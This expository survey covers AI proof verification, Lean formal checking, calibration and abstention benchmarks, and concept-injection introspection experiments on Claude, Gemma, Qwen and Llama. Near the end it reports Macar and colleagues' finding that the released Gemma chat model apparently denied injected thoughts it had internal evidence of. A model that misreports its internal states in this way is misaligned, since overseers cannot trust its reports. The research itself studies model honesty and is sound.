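| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 judgments give full marks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
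| All 8 judgments by the original, untrained copy | 31.6% | 22.8% |

Rejecting 81% of correct proofs only slows Moshkov and colleagues' system, because it keeps a rejected proof, revises it and can still submit it if it finds nothing better. A false acceptance is worse because it ends the search with a bad proof. In Yu and colleagues' small networks, which discarded every step they rejected, a much lower rate of false rejection was enough to make checking harmful.

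The two trained copies were useful as checks on each other even though both came from the same original model. One copy alone accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other rejected six of them. Of the two proofs that passed every check, one had only a minor formal slip. The other used an invalid symmetry argument to reach a conclusion that a simple counterexample showed to be false. That proof received full marks in all sixteen judgments, and the original model also gave it full marks all eight times. The true rate of false acceptance may be higher than 1.1%, because the standard came from a jury of language models that had overrated proofs in the contest.

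### Learning to judge can improve solving

Learning to judge solutions may also make a model better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two versions of each of three small Qwen models. One version earned rewards for solving mathematics problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The researchers checked these judgments against reference answers and gave each model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to judge, so a model that always said "correct" would be right only half the time.

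The first two result columns show average accuracy at solving problems from six benchmarks. The other three show how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model size (weights) | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
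| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to judge solutions made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve problems did. Their solutions were also shorter. The largest model used about a quarter as many tokens, which Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute to the model no longer making pointless checks.

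They conclude that training a model to judge answers makes it better at solving problems, but not the reverse. Their results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's judgment improved by 4.4 points when it was trained to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained when trained to judge. One plausible reason that judging helps solving is that a model often has to work through a problem before it can tell whether an answer is right, so rewarding correct verdicts also rewards working through the problem well.

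Yu and colleagues' smallest network likewise became better at solving problems by learning to check. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator began each round as a trained verifier and may have become better at writing proofs for the same reason. If so, some of its success would come from having learned to check rather than from the checks it performs.

### Formal proof checking

A formal proof checker doesn't rely on a language model to judge each step. In Lean, the most widely used system in this work, the theorem and its proof are computer code, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds or how confident the model is. Prose proofs are still easier to read, which is why Huang and Yang chose to work with them.

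In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

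OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the construction the error affected. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. About 45% of all the manuscripts included some Lean code.

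Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so it makes sense that the error was in a manuscript without Lean code. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the formally checked manuscripts are more reliable. All three stem from one mistake, and a mistake placed at random among the 722 manuscripts would have had a 55% chance of landing in one without code. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) considers normal for research at this level.

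The main weakness of a Lean check is that the code may prove a different statement from the one in the paper. Xena gives an example of an easy mistake, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. This version is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a well-formed statement, though not as a theorem. A mistake that made a statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

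OpenAI's release shows why someone has to compare the code with the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena reported that many of the papers still hadn't been tested systematically.

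Comparing the statements can be a large job. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proved the theorem from them. Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author could check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

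Lean can also be wrong. The core program that decides whether a proof is valid has had a bug, and a second program used to check it would need checking too. Such faults are rare. They are also unrelated to the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof, so Lean is a better check than another reading by the same model. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems verified by Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority." He doesn't consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself.

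## Stating confidence and declining to answer

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal proof to check. If someone asks who won an engineering award in 2010 and the model doesn't have the answer, the most useful response is "I don't know", because it avoids giving the user a wrong answer.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tests models' factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience, which lets them decline to answer. The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. In September 2026, the company reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

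Suppose two systems each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses wrongly on 92% of the other 40 and declines the rest, which adds about 37 wrong answers, so about 62% of the answers it gives are right. The second guesses wrongly on only 51% and declines the rest, which adds about 20 wrong answers, so about 75% of its answers are right. The second system does better only because it declines more of the questions it can't answer.

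A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A hypothetical third system can answer the same 60 questions correctly and would get the rest wrong, but it declines half of all questions at random. It gives 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Declining at random cuts its hallucination rate from 100% to 29% (20 out of 70), yet only 60% of its answers are right, the same as before. Evaluators therefore have to check that a model still answers the questions it can get right. Artificial Analysis noted that GPT-6 Astra's lower rate came without any loss of accuracy.

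Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong, which is consistent with adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. Under that rule, the first two systems would score about 23 and 40 out of 100.

### Calibration and discrimination

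To decline the right questions, a model needs some measure of confidence. Researchers often test its calibration by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the calibration error is 10 points.

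Discrimination is another name for sensitivity, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The statistic d′ measures it for an alarm with one fixed setting, and the area under the ROC curve measures it across all settings. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence needed to accept an answer falls. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

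For example, suppose three right answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers have 70% and 30%. That makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the area is 5/6, or 0.83. Random confidence gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An area below 0.5 means that confidence tends to be higher for wrong answers.

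Halving every confidence in that example would change the calibration but not the order, so the area would stay the same. Developers can therefore often repair poor calibration afterwards with a simple formula, but this doesn't work for poor discrimination, because rescaling that preserves the order can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

A model also needs a rule for turning confidence into a decision. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use a scoring scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and declining earns nothing. A model with confidence *c* can expect *c* − (1 − *c*)λ points from answering. It should therefore answer only if

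*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

If the penalty for a mistake is 1 point, the model should answer when it is at least 50% confident. This threshold rises to 91% for a 10-point penalty and 99% for a 100-point penalty. The rule depends on calibration as well as discrimination because it compares the model's confidence with a fixed number.

### Information inside the model

A model's activations may contain information about whether its answer is right. Researchers need separate evidence to show that the information is there, that it affects what the model does, and that the model can state it.

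Much of the research on stated confidence goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). In its best-known method, researchers show a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability of the word "True" as the model's confidence. According to *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), Kadavath and colleagues found this confidence fairly well calibrated.

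Orgad and colleagues compared this method with two others. One used the lowest score the model gave to any token in its answer. The other was a small classifier that took the model's activations at the answer itself as input and was trained on answers marked right or wrong. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for two models on trivia questions, on sentences where gender stereotypes may mislead a model about who a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and on mathematics.

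| Model and test | Model's own verdict | Token scores | Classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The activations contained more information about errors than the models' verdicts did. Orgad and colleagues also had a classifier choose among 30 of the model's answers to the same question. On some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points.

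But the classifiers had an advantage over the models' verdicts because they had been trained on marked answers from the same kind of test. When Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier on one test and used it on another, it rarely did better than the token scores, except between tests that needed similar skills. The activations therefore don't seem to contain a single signal for truth that works on every subject. The classifiers may also have been partly detecting how hard each question was, which an outsider could estimate too. With Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, a classifier that read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already scored 0.76.

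### Confidence and changes of mind

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether confidence affects what a model does next. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

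Gemma switched answers more often the less confident it had been at first, even when the prompt hid its first answer and contained no advice. This suggests that the information in its first-round probabilities still affected its second-round choices.

However, Gemma overreacted to disagreement. If a model is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers its odds to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is 63%. The model should become less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as the rule required. In the example, a drop that large would leave the model at about 37%, so it would switch. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose advice carries no information on a question with two options, made Gemma switch more than half the time unless its initial confidence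 was above about 77%. Advice that agreed with Gemma had roughly the right effect.

Seeing its own first answer, by contrast, made Gemma less likely to change it. When the prompt showed that answer and gave no advice, Gemma never switched, and its confidence was 21 points too high on average. Given opposing advice, it switched 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but 39% when it was visible. A self-check that shows a model its own answer may therefore raise its confidence without giving it any new evidence.

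### Confidence and declining

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, again taken from its probabilities, predicted which questions it would decline in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's general difficulty, its wording or how easily one could look up the answer. GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

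This was still a poor way to filter out errors. Accuracy on the questions GPT-4o answered rose only to 69.1%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. On a separate set of questions, the confidence taken from its probabilities had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, so declining the questions with the lowest confidence should have worked much better. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer and advice to play safe, which may have made GPT-4o too cautious.

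To test whether confidence causes a model to answer or decline, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of a larger Gemma model. They took its average activations on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not, all answered correctly, and calculated the difference between the two averages. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. Unchanged, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. At the strongest settings, it declined 66.5% when they shifted the activations towards low confidence and 7.0% when they shifted them towards high confidence.

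This is good evidence that something in the activations controls declining, but it may not be purely confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline, so the difference in activations may partly represent a tendency to decline. In their statistical analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice accounted for 26%.

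The researchers also asked each of four models, in a separate prompt, to rate its first answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, and the two measures agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. The ratings still helped predict when all four models would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. A model's stated confidence therefore reflects something that affects its behaviour, but it differs from the confidence in the model's probabilities, which raises the problem of what to do when the two conflict.

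The larger Gemma's activations just before its answer predicted both measures of confidence fairly well, but they predicted whether the answer was right much less well, with an area of 0.59. Orgad and colleagues' results were far higher, though they read the activations at the answer itself, in other models and on other tests.

### Stated confidence under penalties

Wang and colleagues told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and asked them to state their confidence and decide whether to answer or decline. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was extreme. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

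The researchers then applied their rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to submit. The table shows four of the ten models they tested on Humanity's Last Exam. Scores are averages for penalties of 10 or more, scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
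| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often gauge their uncertainty but don't act on it. The table supports only the second claim. Every model's stated confidence was far too high, with a calibration error of at least 47 percentage points on this exam. A system that declined every question would score 0, higher than any of the ten models scored even with the rule. With a penalty of 10, the rule submits only answers with a stated confidence of at least 91%, so much of its benefit probably came from declining nearly every question.

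These results seem to conflict with GPT-4o's readiness to decline, but how often a model declines depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline below a given level of confidence. With the prompt they used for GPT-4o, the larger Gemma hardly ever declined unless the level was very high. After trying 20 paraphrases, they found one that made it decline every question when the required level was 100%. A model that never declines under one prompt may therefore decline under another. The ten models in Wang and colleagues' table also date from 2025, and the newer GPT-6 Astra declined about half of the questions that it didn't answer correctly on AA-Omniscience.

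### Self-checks against simple likelihood scores

Asking a model whether its answer is right takes an extra step, while using the probabilities it assigned to the answer takes almost no extra computation. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the two methods in five small models on multiple-choice questions. The simplest likelihood score sums the log probabilities of an answer's tokens. Another version divides that sum by the number of tokens, so long answers don't automatically score lower.

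On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check was the best signal for Qwen2.5-7B. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for the summed score and 0.56 for the average score. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the summed score did better, at 0.74 against 0.67 for the self-check. For the smallest model, TinyLlama, the self-check's area on TruthfulQA was 0.36, so it tended to give wrong answers more confidence than right ones. Phalod suggests that self-checking may detect shaky reasoning but not fluent false answers. This is plausible because a model that has learned a misconception will probably also rate it as correct when asked.

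Better discrimination didn't always lead to fewer errors. When Qwen2.5-7B answered only the half of the ARC questions it was most confident about, it got 12% wrong using the self-check and 15% using the summed score. When it answered 80% of the questions, it got 27% wrong using the self-check and 24% using the summed score. The comparison isn't quite even, because answers were selected by average score for the self-check and by summed score for the summed score. In some cases the self-check ranked answers better than the average score did but was worse calibrated.

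The self-check helped little or not at all with a small Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of training weakened models' ability to judge their own answers. But Phalod's test may have been unsuitable for this model, which had no chance to write out its reasoning and got only 28% of the ARC questions right, little better than guessing.

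### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 items covering learning, attention, social reasoning and other abilities. On most items, the model answered and then had to choose whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet that the answer was right. The main measure was the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn.

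Five models, including four of Google's Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were right. Eight models withdrew wrong answers at least 15 points more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at 39 points. The remaining six models fit none of these patterns.

The more accurate models tended to be worse at withdrawing their wrong answers. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, ranked first for accuracy and ninth for selective withdrawal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal. The withdrawal ranking is uncertain because the most accurate models made so few mistakes. Judging by its scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro got only one item wrong in the learning test and one in the executive function test, so its withdrawal rate for wrong answers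 in each test depended on a single response.

Cacioli interprets a model's keeping every answer as monitoring without control, but the behaviour is equally consistent with no monitoring at all. Telling the two apart requires evidence from inside the model, such as the evidence from Orgad and colleagues' classifiers.

In another task, models chose whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli presents as a failure to act on good monitoring. But an answer given after a hint earns at most half credit, so taking a hint only makes sense if the model's chance of being right without it is below 50%. Sonnet scored 91% on this task, so answering directly was usually the best choice.

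### Training a model to know what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tried to train this ability directly in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer, so that it could not simply endorse an answer it could see.

Their method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model's weights towards those of the better ones. A correct answer earned 2 points if the copy claimed to know it and 1 point if the copy denied knowing it. A wrong answer earned 1 point if the copy denied knowing the answer and nothing if it claimed to know. Without the extra point for correct answers, a model could get the top score by answering every question wrongly and always claiming ignorance.

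Before training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, a d′ of 0.29. After training, it claimed to know 71% of the answers it got right, but also 31% of those it got wrong, a d′ of 1.02. This was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95, although those models knew far more of the answers. The improvement carried over to other languages and to made-up facts that the researchers had taught the model beforehand, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned which real-world topics tend to be familiar.

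The study also shows that high accuracy can hide poor self-knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of the questions correctly, and its claims about what it knew matched its results 91% of the time. But it claimed to know the answers to about 88% of the questions it got wrong. If it had claimed to know every answer, its claims would have matched its results 93% of the time.

### The claim that models have no metacognition

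Some researchers deny that any of this is metacognition. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models "lack metacognition entirely". They argue that models have no internal monitor of uncertainty, that phrases like "I'm not sure" are only linguistic constructions, and that a model can't suspend judgment because it must always produce an output.

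The first two arguments conflict with the experiments. Activations contain information about likely errors, and changing the activations altered how often Gemma declined. The models' ratings of their own confidence also helped predict which questions they would decline, so those ratings weren't only a matter of wording. The third argument is mistaken because a model can produce text without committing to an answer. It has to produce some token, but the tokens may spell out "I don't know", just as a person who suspends judgment may say so aloud.

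Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that these signals only reflect how strongly the model favours one answer over the others, which would be first-order information about the question and not the model's assessment of itself. Kumaran and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out, although they think the separate effect of the stated ratings counts against it. Whether the behaviour counts as metacognition depends largely on the definition. In Nelson and Narens's account, monitoring means that a higher level receives information about how a task is going and can act on it. Declining to answer when confidence is low looks like a simple case of this, whether or not the model represents itself as having beliefs. Researchers test a more demanding kind of self-knowledge when they insert a concept into a model's activity and ask whether the model notices.

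A weaker version of the claim has better support. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones is generally weak to moderate. They also describe a study in which models, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how well they had done on earlier questions, and tended to remain as sure as before even when they had done badly.

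## Concepts inserted into a model's activity: a test of introspection

Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with whether its answer was right. A statement like "I'm thinking about the sea" is much harder to check, because nobody knows in advance what the model's activity represents, and models can learn to write such sentences by imitating people. To address this problem, Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted a known concept into the activity of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they detected anything.

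### How the experiment works

The first step is to find the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as dust. Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "dust". The difference roughly represents the concept of dust.

Lindsey then started a new conversation. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the dust pattern at the chosen layer while the model read the question and wrote its reply:

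new activity = original activity + strength × concept pattern.

On the other trials he added nothing. The prompt was the same either way, so its wording didn't show whether he had added anything.

The timing of the report matters because adding the pattern also makes a model more likely to write about dust. After writing a few sentences about dust, the model could infer from its own text that something was steering it, as any reader could. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently. A model that reports an injected thought at the very start of its reply has not yet written anything about dust, so the information must have come from its activity.

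Lindsey tested nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The two most capable, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when he injected the concept at the most effective strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models gave no false alarms.

Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection and the model denies every injection it fails to detect. At Opus 4.1's success rate, a report of an injection would be right at least 87% of the time, but a denial would be right only about 56% of the time, slightly better than chance.

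Some denials mentioned the injected concept. With the pattern for "ocean" added, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high injection strengths, models often wrote about the concept without reporting an injection, or produced garbled text.

Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations for the successes. The first was that an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, but injections didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no. The second was that the model claims to detect a thought only because this lets it talk about the concept. When Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept even if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of trials.

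Another experiment tested whether models use such information without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply at a point where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that word, the model said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it. This suggests the model consulted its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to say "bread". Such a check can mislead, since the model hadn't chosen the word in either case.

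### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lindsey's measure of success combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeating the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials with usable replies, and Llama in 31.7%. Even at the best layer for naming, Qwen named the right concept in only 13.9%, and Llama in 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

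The most common wrong guess for both models was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been close to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. When a model names the right concept, it may do so only because the injected pattern made that word more likely. Two further experiments support this. Putting the concept word into the conversation beforehand raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4. When the researchers stopped injecting the pattern before Qwen began its reply, Qwen named the concept much less often, without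 a similar fall in detection.

Lederman and Mahowald's control questions also show that some reports of injections are just agreement with a strange suggestion. At one setting, Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of usable replies, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported injections in another model as often as in itself. But at the layers they consider most informative, it reported injections in itself more often than it said yes to any control question.

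The models might also be detecting anything unusual, not specifically changes to their activity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this by adding a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the models could report an injection, a manipulated prompt or no intervention, neither could reliably tell the first two apart.

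Suppose a calculator has a light that comes on whenever the voltage in its circuits is unusual. The light would come on if someone tampered with the wiring, but also if someone typed in a very strange sum. It carries information about the inside of the calculator, but labeling it "Someone has tampered with the wiring" would overstate what it detects.

Singh and colleagues couldn't inject concepts into Claude, because only Anthropic has access to its activations. Lindsey's results include some evidence that Claude models can keep an injected concept apart from the text in the prompt. When he injected an unrelated concept while a model read a sentence, the model could often name the concept if asked about its thoughts and repeat the sentence word for word if asked about the text. But he asked about each separately, so this doesn't show that Claude could tell whether an injection or the prompt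 had caused something unusual.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model may deny an injection even though its activity contains evidence of one. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues studied this in *Latent Introspection* (2026), using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly small open model. They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only from traces in its stored record of that exchange. They measured the probability that the model assigned to the answer "yes" rather than collecting replies.

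With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier activity and summarised Lindsey's findings. This raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only 0.8% without one.

The researchers examined the network's intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's activity to show roughly which word the model would produce if processing stopped there. Signs of detection appeared around layer 48 of 64 and were strongest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on trials with an injection. They weakened sharply in the last two or three layers, so the model's final answer understated the evidence in its activity.

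The figure of 39.9% depends heavily on the prompt and the model. When asked whether some concept seemed especially prominent, the same Qwen model separated the two kinds of trial with 68% to 84% accuracy, whichever document accompanied the question. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as a change to the weights worked about as well as the correct description, so the model didn't seem to identify what the researchers had done. The explanatory document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is below chance.

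Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected, and measured how much information its probabilities gave about the right one. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits, and guessing would give none. The plain prompt gave 0.61 bits, and the prompt with the explanatory document gave 1.05. The best of the 24 combinations of prompt and document gave 1.66. With that combination, the model almost always identified "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread".

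This seems to conflict with the finding that models detect injections without knowing their content. But Lederman and Mahowald argue that reading a concept from the model's activity shows only that the injected pattern is still there, not that the model has recognised it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injected pattern affects the answer given by Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found "gates", components of the model's activity that push it towards answering "No", and "evidence carriers", earlier components that respond to many kinds of injected pattern. When a pattern activates enough evidence carriers, they suppress the gates, and the model becomes more likely to report an injection. Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, which supports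 the separation that Lederman and Mahowald found.

The researchers compared three versions of the model. One of them was the chat model with a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests removed. They removed it because they suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage of training only | About 40% | 42.3% |
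| Released chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model with the refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart, with a d′ of about zero, while the third had a d′ of about 1.8. Removing the refusal pattern made the model more prone to answer "yes", which explains the extra false alarms. But the large rise in correct detections suggests that the released model had been denying injections it had evidence of.

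Macar and colleagues also tested another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, after successive stages of training. After learning to imitate good replies, the model still could not detect injections, and it gave more false alarms than correct detections. The ability appeared after the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. None of this training was meant to teach the ability, and the researchers found that no particular subject among the pairs was necessary for it.

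### How Claude 3.5 Haiku describes its addition

Detecting an unusual pattern is very different from explaining how one reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel processes. One estimated the total at around 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total must end in 5. Together these gave 95, the number ending in 5 closest to the estimate.

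When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as taught in school. The answer was right, but the model had not reached it that way. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had separately learned a different way of adding during training.

Anyone could have written the model's explanation of its arithmetic from the question alone. It is like a "carried 1" message from a part of the calculator with no link to the carry circuit. Unlike this explanation, an injection report changes when the model's activity changes and the prompt stays the same. But a model's success at detecting injections gives no reason to trust its account of its arithmetic, which depends on different information.

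### What should count as introspection

Researchers disagree about whether an accurate report caused by an internal state is enough to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that it is. They call this definition "lightweight" because it doesn't require consciousness or any special, direct access to the state.

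Comșa and Shanahan apply their definition of introspection to two replies from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have done that, and they reject the description as imitation of human writers. In the second, they asked Gemini about its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. Gemini reasoned that its recent replies had been consistent and unsurprising, so its temperature was probably low, which was correct. They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text led to the report.

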